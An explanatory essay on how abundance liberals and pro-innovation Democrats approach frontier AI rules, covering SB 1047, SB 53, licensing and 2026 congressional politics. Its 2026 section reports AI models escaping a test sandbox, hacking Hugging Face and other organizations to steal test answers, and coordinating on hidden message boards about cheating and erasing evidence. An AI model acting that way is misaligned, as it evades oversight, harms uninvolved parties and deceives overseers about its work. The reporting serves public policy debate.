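# Abundance Liberals, Pro-Innovation Democrats and the Rules for Frontier AI

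## Who are the abundance liberals and pro-innovation Democrats?

Abundance liberalism is the view that liberals should make housing, energy, infrastructure and innovation easier to produce, partly by removing procedures that block them. Its adherents are mostly American Democrats. "Pro-innovation Democrat" is a looser label for elected Democrats who see the technology industry as a source of jobs and national strength and want government to help it grow, whether or not they share the abundance liberals' interest in zoning. Both groups became important to AI policy around 2024, when legislators began to write safety rules for the most capable AI systems and some of the strongest doubts about those rules came from inside the Democratic Party.

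### Where the idea came from

In 2019 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen published an essay in *The Atlantic* calling for a new field of research, which they named progress studies. It would study why some places and periods produce so much more scientific and economic advance than others, and how to get more of it. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, which is critical of the abundance movement, counts the essay among the movement's earliest texts and describes how progress studies then mixed with other currents, including libertarianism and supply-side progressivism.

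In 2021, *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein called for what he termed "supply-side progressivism." He argued that progressives had concentrated on helping people buy things, with rent vouchers or insurance subsidies, and had neglected the supply of those things. If a city adds vouchers but no apartments, landlords collect much of the money. Derek Thompson, then at *The Atlantic*, coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022. He and Klein published the bestseller *Abundance* in March 2025.

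Thompson outlined the abundance movement's history of liberalism in an interview with DiResta, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Lawfare Daily*. From the New Deal through the 1950s, he argued, American government built vast numbers of houses, highways and rural power lines. It also went too far, running highways through poor neighborhoods and polluting air and water. Liberals responded in the 1960s and 1970s with laws and lawsuits that let individuals stop the state, or a company, from changing the physical world. Thompson credits those laws with cleaner air and water. He objects that liberals kept blocking projects after the original problem had passed, since the country is now short of housing, clean energy and working infrastructure, all of which require construction.

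Two statutes come up constantly in this argument. The National Environmental Policy Act makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, and California's Environmental Quality Act puts similar duties on state and local agencies. Opponents can sue over whether a study is adequate, so each review becomes a veto point, a stage where a person or body can stop or delay a project. Public hearings can be veto points too. Thompson gives the example of a council meeting in Durham where a woman opposed a housing development because a new neighbor might feed an apple to her diabetic, or pre-diabetic, horse. The people who attend such meetings tend to be richer, whiter and more likely to own a house than the people who would live in the new buildings, and Thompson wants officials to also consider the interests of those who don't attend.

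Abundance liberals want more state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, so they are not making a general case for smaller government. Thompson's favorite success is Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that helped cut vaccine development from eight or nine years to ten months during the Covid pandemic. Officials backed several vaccine technologies at once, paid to speed up trials, contracted with the manufacturer Corning for glass that would survive very low temperatures, and gave the doses away. A libertarian might dislike permits as much as Thompson does, but would not usually want more state capacity.

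### Four groups under one label

Commentators often run together four groups of people who hold different jobs and answer to different audiences.

The abundance writers include Klein, Thompson and Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter *Slow Boring*. Inclusive Abundance does much of the organizing, and the Niskanen Center, a think tank, published a plan for an "abundance faction" in June 2024. The movement extends beyond the Democratic Party. Inclusive Abundance's list of allied groups includes the libertarian Cato Institute, as The New Republic points out, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, headlined the 2025 Abundance conference with Klein and Thompson. Some of its money comes from technology fortunes. The movement has few rank-and-file members, and its ideas gain influence through politicians who read its work.

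Tech-district members of Congress represent districts with major technology employers. Ro Khanna's Silicon Valley district includes the headquarters of Apple and Nvidia, and Zoe Lofgren represents part of San Jose. Suhas Subramanyam's Virginia district includes Loudoun County, which has the densest cluster of data centers in the world. In September 2026 he and Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses, with a federal framework for AI among its goals. Because geography and constituents define this group, its members can disagree about taxes, health care or nearly anything else.

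The New Democrat Coalition is a caucus of centrist, business-friendly House Democrats. It was already the largest ideological bloc among House Democrats before the 2026 elections, with more than 100 members, according to Roll Call's *New Dems look to boost ranks and build clout* (2026). After the elections it grew to 142 members, a little over half of the Democrats who will sit in the new House, according to the coalition's *New Dems Welcome 40 New Members, Coalition Grows to Record 142 Members* (2026). The Blue Dog Coalition is smaller and further to the right. Although membership is a fair guide to a representative's attitude to business, it is a poor predictor of votes on a particular AI bill, since members joined for many reasons and most did so before frontier AI was an issue.

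Governors courting investment compete with other states for factories and data centers, and they also sign or veto the state laws that companies complain about. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania announced a $20 billion Amazon data-center investment in 2025. Gavin Newsom governs California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based. Voters can also push governors to restrict such projects, as in New York, where Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year moratorium on large new data centers in 2026.

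The groups overlap. Newsom is an investment-minded governor who also acted on the abundance writers' favorite cause, signing laws in June 2025 that exempt much urban housing from California's environmental reviews. A month earlier, centrist Democrats launched an Abundance Caucus in Congress, the same week Klein briefed Senate Democrats at their annual retreat. The source for both the launch and the briefing is a critic, Aaron Regunberg, a former Rhode Island legislator, whose complaint helps show where Khanna fits.

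Economic populists want Democrats to direct public anger at billionaires and monopolies, and Regunberg (2025), in *Why the “Abundance Agenda” Could Sink the Democratic Party*, fears that the abundance writers will redirect it at bureaucracy and local rules. He does not object to building more homes, and he quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, the country's best-known democratic socialist, attacking exclusionary zoning in 2020. Thompson had given him grounds for his fear by saying in a podcast interview that the book was trying to win a "coalitional fight" over the future of the party. Khanna is on the populist side of that fight. He co-chaired Sanders's 2020 presidential campaign and belongs to the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the centrists' main rival in the House. This section includes him only because he represents a tech district. Neither his early doubts about AI safety law nor his 2026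 proposal to license AI models should be taken as the position of abundance liberals or of the New Democrats.

### Terms for the rules

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. This set changes as models improve, so legislators usually define it by something measurable. They commonly use a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, sets this threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

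SB 53 is a transparency rule. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, but it leaves the decision to release a model with the company. Under a licensing law, a developer needs government approval before it trains or releases a model, and it must wait while the agency decides. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who has read *Abundance*, because licensing, unlike a duty to publish, creates a veto point.

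Several bills from 2026 fall between the two. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act. It would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *AISN #78*, a newsletter issue from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Companies would not need permission before starting this work. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would leave control with developers but require them to be able to throttle or shut down their own systems.

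Preemption is the use of federal law to override state law. Congress can set a federal floor, a national minimum that states may exceed, or a federal ceiling, which forbids them to go further. If Congress copied SB 53, New York could still add compulsory outside audits under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress can also preempt state laws without replacing them. A 2025 proposal would have kept states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years and set no federal safety rule, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

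### What happened in 2026

Catastrophic risk from AI had been slowly entering ordinary politics since the spring, though politicians had no incident to point to. On April 29 Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together to call for international coordination on AI safety. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* grouped the event with similar efforts on the right.

On July 16 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a stronger, unreleased model. The company had removed the models' guardrails and confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Without being told to, the models broke out of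 the sandbox and hacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to one of the tests. They were outside the sandbox for several days before OpenAI noticed, and they broke into other companies as well. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, then searched its own records and found that Claude models had hacked three organizations from supposedly sealed environments, in one case as early as April.

The damage was limited, but the records of how it happened were more disturbing. *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* (Muncaster, 2026) reported in late August that the agents had coordinated through unauthorized message boards. In tens of thousands of messages, they discussed how to cheat on their tasks and how to erase the evidence. OpenAI itself adopted the phrase "warning shot" at that time.

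On September 8 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his equity. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. In a post on X he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He particularly feared recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, explains that models already carry out long tasks on their own, and that once the task is to train the next model, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and stayed in his job, publicly agreed with Coxon.

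Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Fortune (2026) reports that Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. Yglesias (2026), in *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, gives two reasons for the greater attention. The first is that the Hugging Face attack had made catastrophic risk feel more real. The second is that most people assume anyone who thought AI so dangerous would refuse to build it, so executives who warned of disaster and kept working looked as if they were selling something. Coxon acted as most people would expect a frightened man to act. This seems a better explanation than the content of his post, which added little to what Leike and others had written.

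Dozens of members of Congress called for action within the week. Democrats led the calls, joined by a smaller number of Republicans, and these were lawmakers who seldom took a forceful part in debates on AI, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). OpenAI asked for mandatory national safety requirements. The members agreed far more on the urgency of acting than on what to do, Solender (2026) found in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Lieu promoted his kill-switch bill. Sanders announced legislation with Representative Greg Casar of Texas to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wanted a bipartisan select committee. One senior Democrat on a House committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," but favored the select committee anyway because it would save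 other committees' staff from having to learn about AI.

Republican leaders declined to act. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation and President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. Two weeks later, the White House had its own accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed by six AI companies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in October. By then, many Democrats had begun to describe AI legislation as work for 2027, if they won.

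Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. They flipped seven Republican Senate seats to reach at least 54, according to the election-night count in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). By November 22 they had secured at least 258 of 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). Mesa attributes the result to the war with Iran, high prices and Trump's unpopularity, and the strategists he interviewed mostly read it as a rejection of the president. AI does not explain the result. At least five candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America won, as did moderates such as Roy Cooper of North Carolina.

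The election enlarged every faction. According to Politico reporting excerpted in Political Wire's *Democrats Find Peace in Size of Majority* (2026), House Democrats expected to have more than 20 Blue Dogs and more than 100 Progressive Caucus members alongside the larger New Democrat group, with a majority wide enough that no single group would have an obvious edge. The margin is tighter in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. The 54 Democrats there must win over at least six Republicans to pass any AI law, and Trump can veto what they pass.

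### Timeline

- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of frontier AI.
- March 18, 2025: Klein and Thompson publish *Abundance*.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate removes the proposed block on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws, and Hochul signs New York's own safety law for frontier AI, the RAISE Act.
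- July 16, 2026: Hugging Face announces the attack that OpenAI later traces to its own models.
- July 28, 2026: More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies publish an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research.
- September 8, 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- September 29, 2026: Six AI companies sign the White House accord.
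- November 3, 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.
- November 25, 2026: Leading Democrats demand new restrictions on AI after a report on safety alarms inside the frontier companies, as Mills (2026), in *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter*, describes.
- December 2026: The outgoing Congress, with Republicans still in control of both chambers, enters its last weeks. The new majorities take their seats in January 2027.

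## What does the abundance argument say about dangerous AI, and do its writers agree?

Klein and Thompson developed the abundance argument using examples like apartment buildings, power lines and vaccines. Applying it to frontier AI is an extrapolation, and readers have reached opposite conclusions. Some regard AI safety laws as more procedures that will keep something useful from being built. Others think a more capable government ought to manage dangerous technologies. Both groups can quote Klein and Thompson accurately, because the argument calls for both removing rules and making government better at its job.

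### The argument, step by step

The abundance argument starts from the claim that rules cause many shortages. When more people want to live in a city, builders would normally put up more homes. If zoning and reviews stop them, newcomers bid up the price of existing homes. In *Derek Thompson on Abundance and a New Political Order*, by DiResta, Frazier and colleagues (2025), Thompson points out that Texas, rather than California, leads the country in building renewable energy, although climate is a priority for few Texas legislators. He thinks this is because Texas lets the markets for housing and energy sites work a little better.

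The abundance argument next holds that veto points add up, because a project has to survive them all. If a developer faces ten stages and has a 90 percent chance of getting through each, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Nobody decided that about two-thirds of projects should fail, and a defender of any single stage can truthfully say that it lets nine in ten go ahead.

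Klein and Thompson therefore conclude that voters should judge government by what gets built. Thompson cites as a warning the $42 billion that Congress authorized under President Biden to extend broadband. Someone who works on transportation policy in a Southern state told him that the paperwork included requests for commitments on workforce development and other progressive priorities, that the Commerce Department kept sending the application back for changes, and that three years later the state had no new broadband. Klein uses the term "everything-bagel liberalism" for legislators' habit of attaching so many worthy goals to a program that it cannot achieve its original one.

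For housing, Thompson wants approval "by right," which means the city must quickly approve any proposal that meets the building code, without another round of reviews and public comment. The code would still require fire exits and safe wiring. Thompson therefore objects to officials' open-ended discretion over approval much more than to safety standards.

He also supports a large role for government where private deals hurt other people. "Markets can't see pollution, government can," he said, explaining why clean energy needs public policy. He called housing the place where "a little bit of libertarianism" enters his thinking, which implies that he does not want it everywhere.

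### AI in the 2025 book

*Abundance* opens with a three-page science-fiction sketch of life in 2050, with clean energy, plentiful housing, supersonic jets and no poverty. AI has made workers so productive that most finish a week's work in a few days, and the public shares the profits because AI draws on everyone's accumulated knowledge. The Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) cites the sketch as evidence of the authors' techno-optimism. The project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, has followed the abundance movement with suspicion.

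The Revolving Door Project also collects what abundance writers have said about technology. In one interview it quotes, Thompson recalled a passage in the book about AI's appetite for electricity. He and Klein hoped this demand would drive permitting reform for clean energy. Klein has said he also had a wider purpose, which was to repair liberals' relationship with technology, because he thinks many progressive goals are out of reach without new inventions. In his view, liberals came to associate technology with oligarchs and disinformation after 2016, and in their anger at the companies began to give up on technology itself.

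AI appears here as a source of wealth and a large user of electricity. Klein was writing about its dangers elsewhere. When Frazier interviewed Thompson in March 2025, Frazier mentioned Klein's warnings about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Klein thought it might arrive as soon as the following year and that the country was not at all ready. Frazier then asked what belonged on the abundance agenda. Thompson named housing by right and faster delivery of federal programs, but not AGI, so the book's readers had to work out what its theory implied for frontier AI.

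### Frazier's case against state AI procedures

Kevin Frazier, an AI law fellow at the University of Texas, used the abundance argument to support fewer rules for AI. He wrote *From Paralysis to Progress* while Congress was considering the 2025 proposal to block state AI laws, and in it he called AI policy the abundance movement's first high-stakes test.

Frazier begins with the ways procedures go wrong. People with time, money and strong feelings tend to capture them, as homeowners do at zoning hearings. Agencies may lack the staff or expertise to run them. California, for example, has struggled to get its privacy agency fully working, although Frazier thinks the law behind it had a laudable aim. Even a procedure that works as intended can use up the resources it was meant to direct. He says environmental impact statements take three years on average for certain projects, and the money and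 expertise spent on them are then unavailable for construction. Finally, a long and unpredictable process deters people from applying, so a housing developer who faces one will build in another town.

Frazier sees the same pattern in three state efforts. New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, proposed audits. Colorado's 2024 AI law imposed extensive reporting duties, and Vermont had considered a new government body to oversee AI. Each might look prudent alone, he writes, but policymakers should presume that together they will produce "procedure-induced paralysis." Startups and developers of public-interest tools would abandon projects, move to friendlier states or sell to larger companies that can afford the lawyers. Nobody could measure much of this loss, because it would consist of products that were never made.

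He wants regulators to define measurable outcomes for safety and fairness and let companies decide how to meet them. He also favors sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with lighter rules, and a federal baseline that could override conflicting state laws.

Frazier's account of accumulating burdens is persuasive for a small company that sells hiring software in fifty states, but much weaker for frontier AI. Colorado's law dealt with automated decisions about things like jobs and loans. The RAISE Act deals with catastrophic risk and covers only the largest developers, so a startup that never trains a frontier model has no obligations under it. The veto-point calculation also applies only if one project must pass through every stage and each stage can stop it. An audit costs money, but an auditor who can only write a report cannot stop a release.

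His preferred remedy, regulating by outcome, has a different problem. It works well when failures are common and small enough to learn from, as with car crashes, but a catastrophe is the outcome the rule exists to prevent. A regulator therefore has to measure something earlier, such as whether a model tries to escape its test environment or whether thieves could copy it from the company's servers. That requires tests, audits and incident reports, which Frazier asks readers to presume are harmful.

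### The case for a capable state

The other extrapolation starts from Operation Warp Speed. Thompson concludes from it that government should do what the private sector cannot, a rule he credits to the economist John Maynard Keynes. He imagines the official in charge as a "bottleneck detective" who examines the whole process and removes whatever is blocking it. An official responsible for preventing an AI disaster could do the same. That official would probably need more evaluators who understand the systems, more computers for running tests, access to models before release, and legal authority to act on the results. Providing the first two takes money and hiring, and creates no veto points.

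Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, has taken a small step in this direction. Its founder, Derek Kaufman, endorsed more funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology so that the federal government would know more about AI. The Revolving Door Project lists the endorsement as evidence of closeness to the industry. It is at least as plausible that abundance liberals were asking for more state capacity, since the institute develops federal technical standards.

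The companies' own statements strengthen the case. Thompson noted in September 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had repeatedly urged a global pause in AI development, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had said he supported plans to slow down. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, were among the signers of the July open letter on pacing AI research. Most of these people then went back to building stronger models. Thompson writes that, judging by their words, they are begging the world to make them slow down. A company gains little safety by stopping alone if it expects its rivals to keep going, and only an authority over all of them can change that expectation. That job falls to government under the rule Thompson took from Keynes.

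Warp Speed is also a better precedent for safety review than its admirers usually notice. Officials shortened the wait for vaccines by paying to speed up trials, but they did not let manufacturers skip the trials, and the Food and Drug Administration still had to authorize each vaccine before the public could have it.

One weakness is that drug regulators had decades of practice at reading trial results, while nobody has comparable practice with frontier models. Frazier's example of the California privacy agency applies fully here. If Congress gives an unready agency the power to approve models, companies will wait for approval and the public will be no safer. But the example can support either camp, because an agency that cannot do its work may need a smaller task or a larger staff. The choice depends on how much harm would follow if nobody did the work.

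### How far the housing analogy goes

Housing is the movement's best case because blocking homes does much more harm than allowing them. When a city blocks an apartment building, the people who would have lived there pay more elsewhere, commute for hours, or leave. Neighbors of an approved building get construction noise and more competition for parking. These harms are real but local and modest, and a city can usually live with a mistaken approval.

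An AI accident, by contrast, can harm outsiders. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led OpenAI's models to attack it, and the organizations that Anthropic's models hacked were also uninvolved. The damage was small in each case, but the people harmed had no say in the experiment and no share in its profits. Thompson's remark about pollution fits these cases much better than his remarks about zoning do.

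Some AI mistakes are also hard to undo. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, because other people will already have copies.

Supporters of safety rules can still learn from the analogy. Abundance liberals insist that officials consider people who are absent from the meeting. Delaying a model also harms absent people, such as a patient whose treatment arrives a year late because researchers lacked a tool. Legislators will hear from the victims of an AI accident but never from that patient. However, the possible victims of a future accident are absent too, so concern for absent people cannot settle the matter, and legislators have to weigh the size and likelihood of the harms.

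Suppose, for illustration, that a three-month review costs the public $30 billion in delayed benefits, and that the accident it might prevent would cost $3 trillion. One percent of $3 trillion is $30 billion, so the review is worth having if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point. People who fear extinction will say the possible loss is so large that almost any reduction in risk justifies the wait. Skeptics reply that a large enough imagined loss would justify any rule, which is a good reason to ask for evidence that the review would reduce the risk at all.

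### A published plan and a license

Particular rules show the difference between the two camps most clearly. California's SB 53, for example, requires companies to write a safety plan. This takes staff time, but most of the work can overlap with training the model, and no official holds up the release. Researchers, journalists and the company's own employees can then compare what the company does with what it promised. The rule offers little protection against a bad plan that a company follows faithfully, but it slows development so little that an abundance liberal has few grounds for complaint.

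One ground is the history of the National Environmental Policy Act, which on paper is also only a duty to study and disclose, and does not forbid an agency to approve a harmful project. Lawsuits turned it into a way to block projects. A safety plan requirement could likewise be used to block AI releases if any citizen could challenge a plan and a court could freeze the release in the meantime. SB 53 avoids this by leaving enforcement to California's attorney general, who can seek fines. Whether a transparency rule can be used to block releases therefore depends on who may sue and what a judge may order.

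A pre-release license is more burdensome because customers must wait for the whole review, the company loses revenue, and neither knows in advance how long the review will take. The license mostly protects people who would never have used the model, and only if the agency can recognize a dangerous model and is willing to refuse it. Otherwise, the license imposes all the burdens of a zoning hearing with much less justification.

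Thompson's housing reform suggests a more tolerable kind of license. The agency would publish its tests and face a deadline, and it would have to approve any model that passed. But frontier AI has no equivalent of a building code. Builders know which beams hold because many have failed and engineers have studied why. No comparable record exists for frontier models, which may also behave differently under inspection. The agents in the Hugging Face incident discussed how to hide their cheating.

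Timing is another problem, and perhaps the most serious. The stronger of OpenAI's two models broke out before its release, so a license that applied only at release would have come too late. It would also come too late for recursive self-improvement, which would happen inside a company's own data centers. Such a license would make customers wait without covering the more dangerous stage. Lawmakers could instead require approval for training or internal use, but a research team might then need permission repeatedly, which would multiply veto points in the way Klein and Thompson describe. SB 53 is a lighter rule that requires no permission, but it covers some internal activity that a release license would miss, because its safety plans must address the risks of internal use.

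A believer in abundance can still support licensing, but should ask which stage of development a licensing bill covers, what the tests are, how long the agency has to decide, and who will be competent to run the licensing system.

### What the writers themselves now think

By September 2026 several of the movement's best-known writers were taking the danger from AI very seriously. The most detailed account came from *The Argument*, a liberal magazine that Jerusalem Demsas founded in 2025. *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) came out on the morning of the day Coxon resigned, and its subtitle calls for regulating the people who are spending billions on a "machine god."

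Kelsey Piper argues that the leading AI companies' main project, measured by time and money spent, is increasingly to automate their own research. She thinks the public mistakenly believes they mainly make a consumer product. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had risen a hundredfold in six months. It also said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

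Piper then describes the job of a research director if the plan succeeds. Hundreds of thousands of AI agents work on improving the next model. An AI also writes the report on the results, and another report arrives before the director has finished reading the first. According to the report, two years of progress may take two weeks. Companies would reduce human oversight just when the systems most needed it, because there would not be enough people to watch so many agents. Piper is convinced that the public would try to stop this if it knew.

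Her argument depends on AI improving quickly. If each new model came a year after the last and was a noticeable but manageable improvement, she says, society would have time to adapt and make laws. The abundance argument implicitly depends on having that time. Klein and Thompson could look back on fifty years of environmental law, see where it went too far and propose corrections. A government that waited for comparable evidence about RSI might get it too late to act. Anyone who doubts that automated research will move that fast has much less reason to accept rules in advance.

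Yglesias came to the same worry years before most political columnists. He invited Piper onto his podcast in March 2021 to make the case for AI safety, and has talked to people in the field ever since. He was so used to their fears that he at first thought little of Coxon's resignation. His September 14 essay offers an "order of operations" for preventing "a reckless sprint" to RSI. The phrase suggests that he wants development to slow down, but not necessarily to stop.

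Yglesias also explains why researchers who are frightened of AI stay in their jobs, and he doubts that it would help if everyone with safety concerns quit. Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 because they feared that Google, then almost alone in the field, would end up owning a powerful and dangerous technology. Concern about safety helped to create the modern AI industry. Safety-minded people once believed in openness, as OpenAI's name suggests, but most now want private testing before a release.

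He also asks skeptics to argue about whether the risk is real. He complains that opponents of regulation prefer to point out that the people who worried first are strange. He grants that they are, since only an eccentric would have built a career around superintelligence ten years ago. But he notes that the founders of successful long-shot companies also tend to be eccentric, and that these eccentrics predicted the technology better than their critics did. This is a fair reply to ridicule, but it gives less support to the claim that the risk is real, because foreseeing that AI would become powerful is different from foreseeing that it will escape control.

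Thompson's essay from the same week has a more bewildered tone. He imagines a future species reading the companies' blog posts and open letters the way investigators read the logs of OpenAI's agents. The humans keep writing that the experiment may end badly, and they keep running it. He suspects a reader would conclude that they had convinced themselves they had no choice. Thompson is not sure how far to share the industry's fears, and asks whether they rest partly on misconceptions about AI and China. But he had spent 2025 arguing that Americans do too little because they defer to objections. In September 2026 he was describing people who objected to their own work and carried on anyway, a problem that a theory about blocked projects does little to address.

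Klein's position is harder to determine. His 2025 warnings about AGI suggested that he wanted government to prepare for something extraordinary. In 2026 he interviewed Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. On October 9 he spoke with a prominent critic of that outlook, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduces the conversation with the question of whether AI is something like an alien mind or something closer to the revolutionary inventions that people have already learned to live with.

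Narayanan takes the second view, which he and his colleague Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the label doesn't imply that AI is trivial. They reject treating AI as a separate and potentially superintelligent species, a habit they find among both optimists and pessimists. If they are right, society will probably have time to respond as problems appear, which makes Frazier's objections to advance procedures much stronger. Those objections lose most of their force if Piper is right about the speed of automated research. Klein interviewed both sides, which doesn't mean he endorses either.

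Other writers sympathetic to building more have moved away from the September mood. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, had published a guest post that month by Ramez Naam, who argued that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, went further in November. He writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is close and whether to slow frontier development to prevent it. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have, though someone could agree with him and still worry about AI for other reasons.

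The writers do not share a position. Piper, Yglesias and Thompson all treat recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a serious danger, though Thompson still has doubts about the industry's reasoning. Smith thinks the focus on RSI is a mistake, and Klein has kept the question open. They differ because they have different beliefs about how fast AI will improve and how well people will be able to control it, not because they disagree about housing or permits. The abundance argument does not address either question about AI.

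### Is the movement too friendly to AI, or too frightened of it?

Critics have attacked the movement from both sides. The New Republic described it as deeply techno-optimist and pro-AI, and pointed to Cheri Bustos, a former congresswoman who lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle before launching a centrist group with an abundance agenda. Demsas replied in *The Argument*. As quoted by the Revolving Door Project, she said data centers don't need a movement like the one for housing, because developers have little trouble building them. Her reply separates support for abundance from support for whatever the AI industry wants, and Piper's essay in the same magazine is good evidence that people can support one without the other.

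Two weeks after that essay, the complaint came from the other direction in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement* (Pethokoukis, 2026). James Pethokoukis writes about economic policy at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that people across the political spectrum dislike the risk and disruption of a dynamic market economy, and that calls from such people for a permanent ban on "superintelligence" were inevitable.

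Pethokoukis is right that writers who made their names by attacking delay were now worried that one technology was moving too fast. But the best-known of them were not asking for a permanent ban. Piper's subtitle calls for regulation, and Yglesias wanted to prevent a reckless sprint. The prominent bill to ban superintelligence came from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, of the party's populist wing. Pethokoukis also attributes the writers' fear to their temperament, although Yglesias had asked skeptics the week before to argue about the risk itself. An aversion to disruption is an odd thing to attribute to Thompson, who wants faster science and supersonic jets.

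In *Less 'Dune,' more 'Foundation'* (2026), Pethokoukis offers a more constructive version of his view. He thinks AI "doomers" took their ideas from Frank Herbert's *Dune*, a novel set long after humanity destroyed and outlawed thinking machines. He would rather Americans looked to Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, which he reads as a story about patience through a crisis. Patience is sound advice when there will be time to correct mistakes, but Piper wants rules now because automated research could use up that time before anyone outside the companies knew the research had begun.

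## Why did tech-district Democrats oppose California's 2024 AI safety bill?

In the summer of 2024, California legislators had to decide how early to write rules for frontier AI. Supporters of such rules had no incident like the Hugging Face attack to point to. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, had written SB 1047, and both houses passed it in late August. By then, eight of California's Democrats in the US House had asked Governor Newsom to veto it.

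Wiener was also one of the country's leading pro-housing legislators. His 2017 housing law, SB 35, required cities behind on state housing goals to approve many apartment projects without discretionary review, much like the by-right approval Thompson recommends. He wanted fewer veto points in housing, but he still wanted safety duties for frontier AI. His opponents in Congress said little about permits or delay. They argued about the science of testing, open research and the authority of Congress, so abundance politics did not determine either side's position.

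### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would cover a model only if its developer used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Another company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on additional data, would take on the developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency would revise the compute thresholds every year, while the dollar amounts would change only with inflation.

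The duties all concerned "critical harm." The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person, as well as other harms of similar severity. A developer was not responsible if its model only supplied information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

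Before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety plan. The plan had to describe the tests the developer would run and the conditions under which it would order a shutdown. The developer would publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the attorney general on request. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to test whether it could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for those other purposes.

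The shutdown requirement covered training and any copies of the model the developer controlled, but not copies on other people's computers. From 2026, the developer would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted audit. A senior officer would sign an annual statement of compliance, and the developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general.

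The attorney general would enforce these duties in court. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages or an order to stop the company. A court could judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care by looking at the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of companies with similar models.

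SB 1047 was stricter than a transparency rule but did not require a license. A company would assess its own model and could release it without asking anyone for approval. The state would need a court order to stop a release. Wiener thought licensing was too invasive, and he noted that OpenAI's Sam Altman had recommended it to the US Senate in 2023.

### Who asked for a veto

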